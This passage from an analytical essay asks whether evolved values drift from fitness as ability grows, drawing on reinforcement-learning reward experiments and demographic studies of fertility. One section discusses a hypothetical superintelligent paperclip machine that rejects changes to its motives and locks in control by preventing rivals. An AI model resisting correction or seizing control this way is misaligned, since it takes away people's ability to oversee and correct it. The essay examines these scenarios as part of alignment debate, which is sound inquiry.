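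It also suggests a different history from Ayala's account of toolmaking. Heller and Mohlin cite the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis that human intelligence grew mainly because people had to deal with one another. Scheming against someone requires being cleverer than they are, whereas making a tool requires only enough intelligence for the task. If the hypothesis is right, intelligence and moral dispositions shaped each other from early on, and calling either a by-product of the other would be misleading.

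### Drift as a limit on intelligence

The blogger bhauth suggested in a 2023 post, *human intelligence may be alignment limited*, that values may drift from fitness as intelligence increases, and that this may have stopped humans from evolving to be more intelligent.

Suppose a mutation makes people 10 per cent better at whatever they pursue, but also leads them to put 5 per cent less effort into things that help them leave descendants. Their fitness changes by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so the mutation spreads. If the reduction in effort is 12 per cent, the factor is 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968, and selection removes the mutation. Intelligence would rise until the next improvement reduced fitness through drift as much as it raised fitness through ability.

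Bhauth arrives at this hypothesis by ruling out a rival explanation, that harmful mutations limit intelligence because a good brain needs a very precise genetic specification. If that were true, very intelligent people should have similar minds, but their minds vary a great deal. Some people can't picture objects in three dimensions and some can't remember faces, and very intelligent people also differ in such ways.

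This argument isn't very convincing. Thousands of slightly harmful mutations could each lower intelligence a little and still allow many kinds of intelligent mind. There are also more than two possible explanations. Large brains use a lot of energy, and bhauth accepts that higher intelligence requires a longer childhood, which is a disadvantage whatever the child goes on to value.

The hypothesis is still useful because it reconciles two views that seem opposed. Soares and Yudkowsky could be right that more intelligent minds drift further from fitness, and selection could still have kept human values close to it by limiting intelligence rather than correcting the values. But this would limit only inherited intelligence. A society's knowledge has grown enormously without requiring better brains, so a limit on inherited intelligence would not prevent any drift that this knowledge causes.

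### Selection against fixed goals

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies a similar argument to AI. It argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The usual illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The essay accepts that such a machine is possible and that intelligence does not make anyone kind, but it denies that we should expect a machine to keep a goal like that while it improves itself and competes with others.

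According to the essay, a narrow goal takes effort to keep. The machine has to keep recognising paperclips as its understanding of physics changes, and keep caring about them after it learns that the goal was an accident of its training. It has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more effective. It also has to hold off rivals that want only to become more capable and do not have to do any of this. The essay predicts that, over time, agents that value intelligence for its own sake will win out.

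An obvious reply is that a paperclip machine could pursue intelligence just as hard, as a means to more paperclips. Selection acts only on behaviour, as in the model of moral principles, so two machines that behave alike would do equally well whatever their ultimate goals. The essay answers that the difference in goals would show up when the machines reflect on them or meet something unforeseen. That is possible, but the argument depends on how much of a disadvantage the paperclip goal would be, which the essay does not estimate. The disadvantage seems small, because a machine that has mastered physics should need little effort to remember what a paperclip is.

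The essay treats lock-in as the strongest objection: a machine with a foolish goal may only have to win once, and can then prevent any rival from arising. The essay replies that staying in control would still be hard, because the machine would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But these tasks give it a reason to stay intelligent, not to give up a goal such as making paperclips. Without rivals, it would also face much less selection.

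A commenter questioned whether selection favours intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it. The commenter suggested that small programs that copied themselves quickly and took useful tricks from competitors might beat a few highly intelligent ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

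Humans are the essay's main example of goals that broaden as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley became a project to map radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status led people to invent rockets and new branches of mathematics. The same passage also mentions monasteries and birth control, and describes people as alienated from the selection pressures that made them. Human goals broadened without moving towards what selection rewards, which fits Soares's view at least as well as the essay's own.

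## Do goals that suit a limited agent still suit a more capable one?

Researchers cannot give people different drives and count their descendants, but they can do something similar with simulated agents. They define fitness, give an agent some other goal, and measure how much fitness it achieves. The simulations cannot test the view that morality follows reason, because the agents do not ask one another for reasons, but they do bear on the other three views, which disagree about what happens to a goal when the agent pursuing it becomes more capable.

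### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns to choose those that bring it the most reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues found in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can end up much fitter when its rewards are not based on fitness alone.

They distinguish a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life, from an internal reward r, which the agent tries to maximise. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward whose pursuit leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness:

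r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does while it pursues r, and E is the average over the environments it might be born into and the lives it might lead there. The candidates include a reward for fitness itself, so the best internal reward always does at least as well as that one.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with a box of food in each of two corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escapes. The researchers measured fitness as the number of meals and tried 54,000 internal rewards. When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best one gave 0.3 or 0.7 for eating, depending on the state of the boxes, and 0.1 or 0.2 just for opening a box. Agents with this reward learned to run back and forth and eat from both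 boxes, whereas agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward still favoured opening them, so agents learned early where the boxes were and how to open them, and could eat as soon as food appeared. To an observer, this early behaviour would probably look like play.

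The extra reward helps because the agent has limits. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple reward for eating would suffice if the agent could learn for long enough in an unchanging world. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would leave the most descendants by making that their goal, but for anyone who understands less, it helps to value intermediate things such as food and sex.

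This supports one premise of Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, that selection produces drives that correlated with fitness rather than a desire for fitness itself. It also suggests that as people understand reproduction better, selection should increasingly favour those who want descendants as an end in itself. That would bring values closer to fitness, as the fourth view expects, but only if the desire is heritable and selection has time to act.

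### A short-sighted bird

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured how the benefit of giving an agent an internal reward, separate from its designer's reward, changes with the agent's ability. A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares that form three corridors, joined on the left and closed on the right. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the designer's reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise.

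The bird chooses its actions by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. The farthest worm takes six moves to reach and one step to eat, and the reward registers a step later, so a bird that looks eight steps ahead can always find a route to a worm. A bird that looks only three steps ahead often sees no reward and moves at random until it comes close to a worm.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

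reward = f × e + n × (1 − 1/c)

In this formula, e is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation, and f and n are weights. The second part rewards the bird for doing what it has not done recently. An action last taken one step ago earns nothing extra, while one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9n.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward could help it. At depths 1 to 7, the internal reward helped a great deal because it made the bird search the corridors systematically. In some cases it helped at least as much as two more steps of look-ahead. From depth 8 onwards it made no difference, because a bird with the designer's reward already ate as much as possible. They conjecture that, in general, agents without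 limits gain nothing from having a goal different from their designer's.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but could see a worm only when they were on the same square.

| Bird | Weight on food | Weight on recency | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
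| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Unbounded | – | – | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The bird with the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms in a run of 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its model of the world didn't include where it had already looked, so it kept predicting food where it had once found some and got stuck. The best internal reward gave recency almost seven times the weight of food, which kept the bird searching even though its predictions were just as bad. The unbounded bird did better still because it tracked which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

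### A better planner with an old reward

A reward for recency helps a short-sighted bird but is useless to one that can plan a complete route. If ability rises faster than selection can change rewards, the bird will keep a goal that fitted its old limits, and its behaviour may drift away from fitness even though the goal stays the same. Sorg and colleagues did not test this, because they chose a new reward for each depth of planning instead of giving a more capable bird the reward chosen for a less capable one.

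The outcome would depend on the weights. Sorg and colleagues give them for the bird that could not see worms at a distance, so suppose that bird keeps its weights of 0.147 and 0.989 but becomes able to see every worm and plan a complete route. If it went straight from worm to worm, it would eat once every 6.3 steps on average. A worm would appear in the same corridor about every 19 steps, so the bird would repeat its usual moves roughly that often. Its average reward per step would be about

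0.147 / 6.3 + 0.989 × (1 − 1/19) = 0.023 + 0.937 = 0.960

If the bird bumped into a wall that it had not hit for 100 steps, it would earn 0.989 × (1 − 1/100) = 0.979. It would therefore gain from doing so, even though this uses up a step and produces no food. It would also gain from any other move that it had not made for about 35 steps or more, and it passes dozens of these on its way to the worms.

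This calculation is simplified because each detour also affects how much reward the bird can get from later moves, but the loss could be large. If detours took up half of its time, the bird would eat once every 12.7 steps, hardly more often than when it could not see the worms. Its much greater ability would have added almost nothing to its fitness, which would be a clear case of the growing shortfall that Soares describes.

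The old reward would be harmless with different weights. In the same calculation, the bird never gains from a detour if the reward for a worm is more than a third of the largest possible reward for recency. It would then go straight to every worm it could see, and recency would affect its choices only when it had no food to aim for, which would no longer happen. An old goal misleads a more capable agent only if it has enough weight relative to the goals that still serve fitness.

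Some goals may also fade by themselves as ability improves. In another of the experiments, the bird could not tell apart two squares in a dark room in the middle of its world. With the designer's reward, it kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions had recently been wrong, so the bird took the long way round and ate more than six times as often. If this bird acquired a sensor that worked in the dark, its predictions would improve and the penalty would shrink. It could then start using the room, whereas a bird with a fixed aversion to darkness would keep avoiding it.

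Sorg and colleagues also tested one reward in a different world, but not with a more capable agent. In the new world, a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm if it took the direct route. There, the bird got 0.0782 worms per step with the reward chosen for the dark room, 0.0806 with the reward chosen for the new world, and 0.0335 with the designer's reward.

The last experiment by Sorg and colleagues comes closer to testing capability. An agent had to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rose above a line, and the designer wanted it to do this in as few steps as possible. The researchers varied how finely the agent could distinguish the arm's positions and speeds. At every level of detail, the best internal reward they found was nearly the same and rewarded the agent for raising the tip, although at the coarsest level it did not help. Coarser distinctions can also be an advantage, because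 they let an agent generalise more from each experience. Even so, both results favour Sotala's view that inherited drives can keep working when circumstances change.

The reward can also change along with the agent. How far a goal lags behind ability then depends on how often the goal is revised. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, developed an algorithm that adjusts an agent's internal reward during its life to improve its performance by the designer's standard. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulation in which evolution keeps changing the rewards of learning agents.

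### When good instincts protect bad values

So far the goals have stayed the same while ability increased. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a way for greater ability to change the goals. Its simulated world contains plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses its moves, and the evaluation network, which does not change during the agent's life, rates its situation. When the rating rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and when the rating falls, less likely. The agent therefore learns to reach situations that its evaluation network rates highly, whether or not they help it survive.

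*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) summarises two effects that Ackley and Littman reported in runs of more than three million time steps. The first, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, is that behaviour early generations had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became inborn. The second, shielding, is that selection stopped removing bad evaluations because they did little harm once agents behaved well from birth.

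Suppose a mutation makes the evaluation network rate being near a carnivore as good. If newborn agents approach carnivores in half of their encounters, they will often learn to approach them more, and the mutation might leave them with 20 per cent fewer offspring. Suppose instead that inborn behaviour keeps newborns away from carnivores in 99 encounters out of 100. They then approach carnivores a fiftieth as often, so if the harm is proportional, the mutation leaves them with about 0.4 per cent fewer offspring. In a population of a hundred agents, chance will usually matter more than a disadvantage that small, so the mutation can spread.

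In this case, the inherited disposition itself drifts. The drift could go unnoticed for many generations, because the agents would still avoid carnivores. But if a new kind of carnivore appeared that they did not recognise from birth, they would have to learn how to respond to it, and their evaluations would reinforce approaching it.

Shielding is a problem for the view that selection keeps moral dispositions close to what is advantageous, because selection can do this only while the dispositions still affect what the agents do. The result fits the first view better, though Soares and Yudkowsky describe a different process, in which drives stay the same while new options change their effects. The capability in this case is also inborn skill rather than the intelligence that lets people invent new options.

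The evidence for shielding is limited. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings, left out the learning rates and did not test their comparisons statistically. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, populations that combined learning with evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone. However, they stopped every trial after 2,000 steps and left it to future work to test whether shielding appears in much longer runs.

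Batali and Grundy (1996) provide better support in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They simulated populations of 60 agents in much simpler worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four possible actions. Arriving in a state adds 1 to an agent's fitness, subtracts 1 or has no effect. The agents never receive information about these effects. As in Ackley and Littman's world, they learn only from evaluations they inherit.

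Batali and Grundy also observed the Baldwin effect. With one design of agent, generation 400 performed better at birth than generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. They then ran a version in which agents started life with random behaviour, so they could inherit evaluations but not skills. With the same design, the evaluations became more closely correlated with fitness than when agents could inherit both. Shielding would lead us to expect this, since agents with no inborn skills depend on good evaluations. With another design, though, the correlation was about the same in both versions, so shielding may depend on how an agent's learning works as well as on how skilled it is at birth.

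### Inaccurate values that work

Even the evaluations that selection maintained were inaccurate. In one of Batali and Grundy's worlds, every action moves the agent one, two or three states forward around a loop of 16 states, numbered 0 to 15. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good for fitness, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 are bad, and the others are neutral. With one design, the correlation between evaluations and fitness was only a little over 0.7 after 200 generations.

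Batali and Grundy print the evaluations of two agents that had different designs but rated the states in nearly the same way. Both gave high ratings to every even-numbered state except state 6 and low ratings to every odd-numbered state. Being even is a crude proxy for fitness in this world, because every good state is even and every bad state is odd, but the agents also rated three even-numbered neutral states as if they were good.

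This mistake helps them. From state 12, an agent can reach only states 13, 14 and 15. None of them is good, and two of the four actions lead to 13, which is bad. An agent that gave high ratings only to good states would find nothing there worth learning. These agents rate state 14 highly, so they learn to go there instead of to 13. But the mistake also led one agent to learn to go from state 7 to state 10, which is neutral, when it could have gone to state 8, which is good. Overall, learning raised the average fitness of that agent's most likely actions from 0.06 to 0.63, out of a possible 0.75.

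Batali and Grundy did not test whether the same evaluations would suit a more capable agent, but their worlds are small enough to work it out. Suppose the agent could plan a long route through the states and wanted to spend as much time as possible in those it rated highly. It would move two places at a time, from 0 to 2 to 4 and so on up to 14, and then back to 0. Half of the states on this route are good. No other route does better, because good states are four places apart and the longest move is three. The crude proxy, which somewhat lowered the less capable agent's fitness, would therefore not lower the better planner's.

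The agent's beliefs could also become more accurate. In a third design, the agent learns to predict which state each action will lead to, and chooses the action whose predicted result it rates highest. Batali and Grundy were surprised to find that the predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations, even as fitness rose. One agent treated the first eight states as if they were the last eight when making predictions. This did no harm, because states eight places apart have the same effect on fitness, and it left the agent with half as many states to evaluate.

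Batali and Grundy explain the decline in accuracy by the order in which predictions and evaluations evolved. In early generations the evaluations were poor, so accurate predictions gave an agent no advantage. Selection instead favoured prediction errors that happened to combine with evaluation errors to produce good actions. Evaluations then adapted to the inaccurate predictions, and there was no selection pressure for either to become accurate.

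The agent whose figures Batali and Grundy print would benefit if its beliefs improved and its values stayed the same. With its own predictions, the actions it preferred had an average fitness of about 0.46. If it predicted every result correctly and kept the same evaluations, the average would rise to between 0.56 and 0.63. (The result is a range because the paper rounds the evaluations to four decimal places, which leaves one of the agent's choices uncertain.) This is a single agent in a tiny world, but it shows that values adapted to false beliefs can still work well with true ones.

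Selection had made these evaluations useful without making them accurate, which is roughly what the fourth view predicts. They would still work for a more capable agent, which favours Sotala's view. However, a better planner in this world still has only the 16 states in which its evaluations evolved, whereas contraception gave people an option that did not exist when their drives evolved. If the agent found a way to reach new states, and the even-numbered ones were bad for fitness, planning better would only make it reach them sooner.

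## Has human behaviour moved away from maximising fitness?

Unlike simulated agents, people keep acquiring options their ancestors never had, and they now have far fewer children. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024. More than two thirds of the world's people live in countries where the rate is below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality and no migration replaces itself. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the rate is below one. Eurostat puts the European Union's rate for 2024 at 1.34.

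The United Nations expects the world's average fertility rate to reach 2.1 births per woman in 2050. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity has probably fallen below replacement already, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They disagree with the UN partly because they put the global replacement level nearer 2.2, since more children die in poor countries (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

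### Fewer births and lower fitness

Behavioural ecologists have generally assumed from figures like these that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*. But fitness also depends on how many children survive to have children of their own. For most of history the human population grew so slowly that women can have averaged only slightly more than two who did. A woman today who has two children, both of whom survive, therefore does about as well as most of her ancestors did. She could do much better, because if she had five or six children, nearly all of them would survive too. Like the forager with a thousand foods, she falls further short of the fitness she could achieve, but her fitness is no lower. Where women average fewer than one child, fitness has fallen as well.

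Even the shortfall may not be real if small families leave more descendants in the long run. A couple whose eight children have one child each will have eight grandchildren, while a couple whose three children have three each will have nine. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of such a trade-off in church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, before modern healthcare. Those records can't show whether the trade-off still exists in rich countries.

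### Four generations in Sweden

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan thinks people no longer behave in ways that maximise fitness. He argues that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to weigh children against these goals, because wealth and status used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. Nearly every child now survives, so these advantages no longer bring more descendants, but people still strive for them. Other researchers have proposed that small families increase fitness in the long run, because parents with few children can give each of them more education and wealth. If this advantage lasts for generations, their descendants might eventually outnumber those of poorer parents with larger families.

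*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested both ideas on about 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. The researchers had records of this group's parents and traced the group's descendants until 2009.

After adjusting for the parents' social position, people whose parents had one or two children got school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people whose parents had seven or more, and their family income as adults was 0.21 standard deviations higher. The benefit of a small family was greatest where the family already had a high social position. A small effect remained among the parents' great-grandchildren, for whom family size explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in education.

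The advantage did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but those from small families did not make up the difference in numbers later. Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, weighted by relatedness. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.8 more children added 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45 to the total.

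Among the Swedes in the study, the total number of descendants rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, without flattening even for the largest families. If a medium-sized family were best, the total would have risen and then fallen. The pattern was the same for people from both high and low social positions. They averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have given them the most descendants.

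This doesn't prove that a couple with two children would have gained from having six more, because the couples who had eight may have been those with the health and help to raise them. The estimate also assumes that all living descendants will have children at the Swedish rates of 2009, whatever kind of family they come from. And because Sweden fought no wars in this period, we can't tell from it whether inherited wealth matters most in a disaster that wipes out poorer lines.

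Even so, if small families led to more descendants, the effect had a fair chance of appearing here, and it did not. This is good evidence for the growing shortfall that Soares describes. Contraception made small families easier to achieve, but according to Kaplan the motive was status. That is close to the desire for respect, which Sotala considers one of the constants of human life. The old drive persisted, but following it now leaves people with fewer descendants.

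### A society's knowledge and a person's intelligence

Birth rates halved within two generations, too fast for a change in inherited intelligence to be the cause. According to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, the recent fall also occurred mainly outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. This suggests that people don't need unusual education or ability to end up with few children, though it doesn't show that education is irrelevant, because educated women in rich countries already had small families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life itself makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none.

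More intelligent people do not always have fewer children. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the conscription tests of 779,146 men, taken at about age 18, to registers of their children. Nearly all the counts of children date from when the men were 50 or older. Men with an IQ below 76 had 1.41 children on average, while the groups above the median had between 1.87 and 1.89.

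Richer or better-educated parents might have explained both the scores and the children, so Kolk and Barclay also compared full brothers, who share their parents and usually their neighbourhood and school. The difference grew. Relative to men with an IQ of 100, the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children and the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more. (Their earlier working paper, *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, gives 0.58 and 0.14, and these figures also survive in the conclusions of the published version.)

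Most of the effect comes from the lowest-scoring men, who were about twice as likely as average scorers to be childless. Kolk and Barclay suggest that men with higher scores find partners more easily and can better afford the two or three children that most people want. If so, intelligence is helping men satisfy a common desire, as Sotala would expect. But it is not helping them maximise fitness, since the most intelligent men still averaged fewer than two children, and men with low scores were overrepresented among fathers of five or more.

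Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found the same pattern among 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. Across these birth years, the average number of children by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, as contraception, legal abortion and higher education became more widely available. Yet the link between ability and family size stayed positive and showed no long-term trend. Changes in Norwegian society reduced family size at all levels of ability, and the more intelligent men did not lead the decline.

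Both studies also show how easily researchers can get the opposite answer. Among Swedish men who became fathers, those in the lowest-scoring group had their first child at 27.6 on average, and those in the highest-scoring group at 31. Before age 30, men with low scores had twice as many children as men with the highest scores, so researchers who surveyed only young adults would have concluded that intelligence reduces fertility.

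Having children later can even help a family line last longer when the population is shrinking. Suppose two lines each shrink by a tenth every generation. After 150 years, a line with 30-year generations has gone through five generations and is at 59 per cent of its original size (0.9⁵), while one with 25-year generations has gone through six and is at 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

Studies of women and of other countries often find that more intelligent people have fewer children. Neither register study could include women, because the conscription tests covered only men. Kolk and Barclay report that most American studies of people born in the second half of the twentieth century found a small to moderate negative link between intelligence and number of children, usually steeper for women. In their working paper, they also cite negative links in Taiwan and China, and a British study in which more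 intelligent women were slightly less likely to become mothers. Some of these studies counted children before people had finished having them, but that probably doesn't explain all the negative links.

Genetic studies give similar results. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite an Icelandic study in which selection acted against genetic variants associated with education, strongly enough to lower average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) also found selection against such variants, with small effects. They suggest an economic explanation, in which people with valuable skills can afford more children but lose more income for each hour spent raising them. Where mothers do most of the childcare, the effect of lost income should be stronger for women, which might explain why the results differ by sex.

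For comparison, the Norwegian figures imply that average IQ would rise by about 0.17 points per decade if every child inherited their father's score. A modest negative link between IQ and number of children among women could cancel that rise. A person's intelligence seems to have a weak effect on family size, and the direction of that effect depends on sex and country, while the conditions of a whole society can halve family size.

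### Moral values and number of children

On the fourth view, selection still acts on moral dispositions. That requires a value to affect how many children its holders have, and those children to tend to inherit it. Castilla-Estévez (2024), in *Examining the Relationship Between Marital (and Parental) Status and Moral Foundations*, pooled 12 samples with 24,521 people to compare parents and non-parents on the five original moral foundations.

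The differences below are in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a randomly chosen parent scores higher than a randomly chosen non-parent, assuming scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| Foundation | Parents minus non-parents | 95 per cent confidence interval | Chance that the parent scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 52% |
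| Fairness | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 51% |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.25 to 0.38 | 59% |
| Authority | 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 60% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.44 | 60% |

Care hardly differs between parents and non-parents, which is odd because, according to the theory, it stems from protecting children. One possible reason is that the questionnaires cover suffering in general, and a person can be devoted to her own baby without being unusually concerned about strangers. Ten of the 12 samples were American. In the other two, parents scored slightly but not significantly lower than non-parents on care.

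Broader social attitudes show a similar pattern. *Conservative social attitudes are linked to higher fertility across 72 countries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes Janko Međedović's analysis of 78,754 people, most of whom answered an online survey in 2021. People who were more right-wing, more religious or less supportive of gender equality had more children on average. The associations were small and varied between countries, and were reversed in a few. Being right-wing predicted having more children among less educated people but not among highly educated people.

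The women in this sample were 29.5 years old on average and the men 31.5, so many of them had not finished having children. If conservatives just have children earlier, the survey exaggerates the difference in final family size, just as a survey of young Swedes would have given a misleading estimate of the effect of intelligence.

Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, largely avoid this problem by counting the children of women aged 40 to 49. Women with less egalitarian views started having children earlier and also ended up with more of them. Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, studied people who had finished or almost finished having children. Worldwide, people at both political extremes had more children than those in the middle, with a larger difference on the right, but the results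 for individual countries were inconsistent.

### Which came first

All of these surveys are cross-sectional. They record people's values and children at the same time, so they can't show which affected the other. Suppose a group of people have identical views on purity at 20. Half of them then have children, and worrying about keeping a toddler away from dirt and disease raises their purity scores by 0.36 standard deviations. A survey at 40 would show the same difference as the table, although nobody's values had affected how many children they had. A third factor could also explain the difference. A religious upbringing might lead people both to value purity and to want a large family. Parents are also usually older than non-parents, so a difference between generations could look like an effect of parenthood.

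Castilla-Estévez favours the explanation that values come first. One of his reasons is that people who had ever been in a committed relationship differed more from those who never had than married people did from unmarried people. He takes this as a sign that moral outlook is stable. But the same result would appear if marriage changed people's values and the change outlasted the marriage. Surveys that measure people's values before they have children and then follow them over time would be much better evidence.

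Even if values do come first, selection on genes would be slow. Breeders predict its effect with a simple equation:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the average parent, counted once for each child, and the average person. Suppose 80 per cent of people become parents, parents score 0.36 standard deviations higher on purity than non-parents, and purity does not affect how many children a parent has. The average parent then scores 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.07 standard deviations above the average person. With a heritability of 0.3, purity would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations per generation, so a rise of one standard deviation would take about 46 generations, or more than a thousand years. The same calculation gives almost no change for care, so this selection would very gradually make people more concerned with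 purity relative to care.

Culture changes much faster. Akaliyski and colleagues scored support for gender equality from 0 to 100 in 78 countries, and the average country rose from 52 to 62 between 1995 and 2022. When every adult counts equally, instead of every country, support rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. Populations grew fastest where support was low, which explains part of the gap. But if each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, support would still have reached only 57.0, so most of the gap arose because support tended to grow less, or to fall, in populous countries. Parents pass on their views by upbringing as well as through genes, so large families can spread a value without any genetic change. That gives some support to the fourth view, but the effect is a fairly weak check on changing values because people can change their minds faster than it operates.

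### Changed values or changed conditions

People in rich societies leave fewer descendants than they could, which is drift in results. Birth rates alone do not show whether they also care less about having children. Suppose a couple devote a share w of their time and money to children, and each child takes a share c. They will have

number of children = w / c

If a couple devotes 40 per cent of their resources to children and each child takes 10 per cent, they have four children. A later couple might have two because each child now takes 20 per cent, or because they devote only 20 per cent to children. Only the second explanation requires values to have changed, but birth records would show two children in either case.

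The United Nations reports that where birth rates are low, people often have fewer children than they wanted, or none when they had meant to have some. Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 14 countries in which 39 per cent of respondents gave financial limits as the main reason for having fewer children than they would like. That suggests that people's circumstances strongly affect how many children they have. But the cost of a child partly depends on what parents think a child needs. A couple who believe that every child should have a bedroom and a university education may decide they can't afford a third, even if they live in a house where their great-grandparents raised six.

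Castilla-Estévez sees the decline in births as partly a change in values, because it has accompanied a worldwide shift towards autonomy and self-expression. But growing wealth could have produced both trends.

Sweden's low birth rate is hard to explain by money alone, because the country has an unusually strong welfare state. Its birth rate has risen and fallen before, mostly because people had children earlier or later, while the number they ended up having changed relatively little. The current decline looks different, with signs of both smaller families and more childlessness, according to Population Europe's summary of work by the demographer Gunnar Andersson. Statistics Iceland (2026) puts Sweden's rate for 2025 at just over 1.4 children per woman. Younger Swedes may want children less than their parents did, or they may want them as much but face obstacles that public support doesn't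 remove, such as the lack of a suitable partner. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people how many children they want before and after their circumstances change.

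## How care and purity spread to new objects

The surveys of parents and non-parents compared how strongly people endorse care and purity. A value can also drift by attaching to new objects while its strength stays the same. Pity for a battery hen may draw on the disposition that makes parents comfort a crying baby, and horror at a burned Bible may draw on the one that makes people spit out rotten meat. It is hard to tell how much of this spread was directly favoured by selection, how much is a by-product, and how much came from culture.

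### From one's own baby to fictional characters

The claim that selection directly favoured parents' concern for their own babies is one of the most secure claims about the origin of a moral disposition. By Hamilton's rule, selection could also have favoured concern for younger siblings, nieces and nephews.

Concern for other children in the camp may have needed no further selection, just as a bird can feed any open mouth in its nest without recognising its own chicks. Most babies within earshot were probably relatives, and picking one up took little time. Concern for adult companions could have begun as a by-product and persisted because companions returned favours, which would make it an exaptation.

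Puppies trigger care as a by-product, like the baby seals in moral foundations theory. Culture then strongly influences which animals benefit. Many people who would never hurt a dog eat pigs, although pigs can suffer too.

Caring about fictional characters is the clearest by-product. A reader who cries over Little Nell in Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop* knows that she never existed and can't be helped. Crying over her does the reader almost no harm, so selection against it would have been weak. Reading stories may be useful practice in understanding people, but that benefit doesn't come from wanting to save Nell.

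People may inherit the feeling of concern, but they largely learn whom to feel it for. Concern for distant strangers usually takes more than a cue. Somebody has to report a famine, for example, and often somebody also has to argue that people so far away matter, as Singer does in his account of the expanding circle.

### Disgust and disease

Many animals protect themselves from parasites through their behaviour as well as their immune systems. *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* gives the examples of social insects managing their waste, crustaceans avoiding diseased members of their own species, and grazing animals keeping away from dung. Human disgust appears to serve the same purpose. *Italian validation of the body odor disgust scale* describes an experiment in which people found a towel with a reddish-yellow stain, resembling blood and bodily fluids, more disgusting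 than one with a blue stain.

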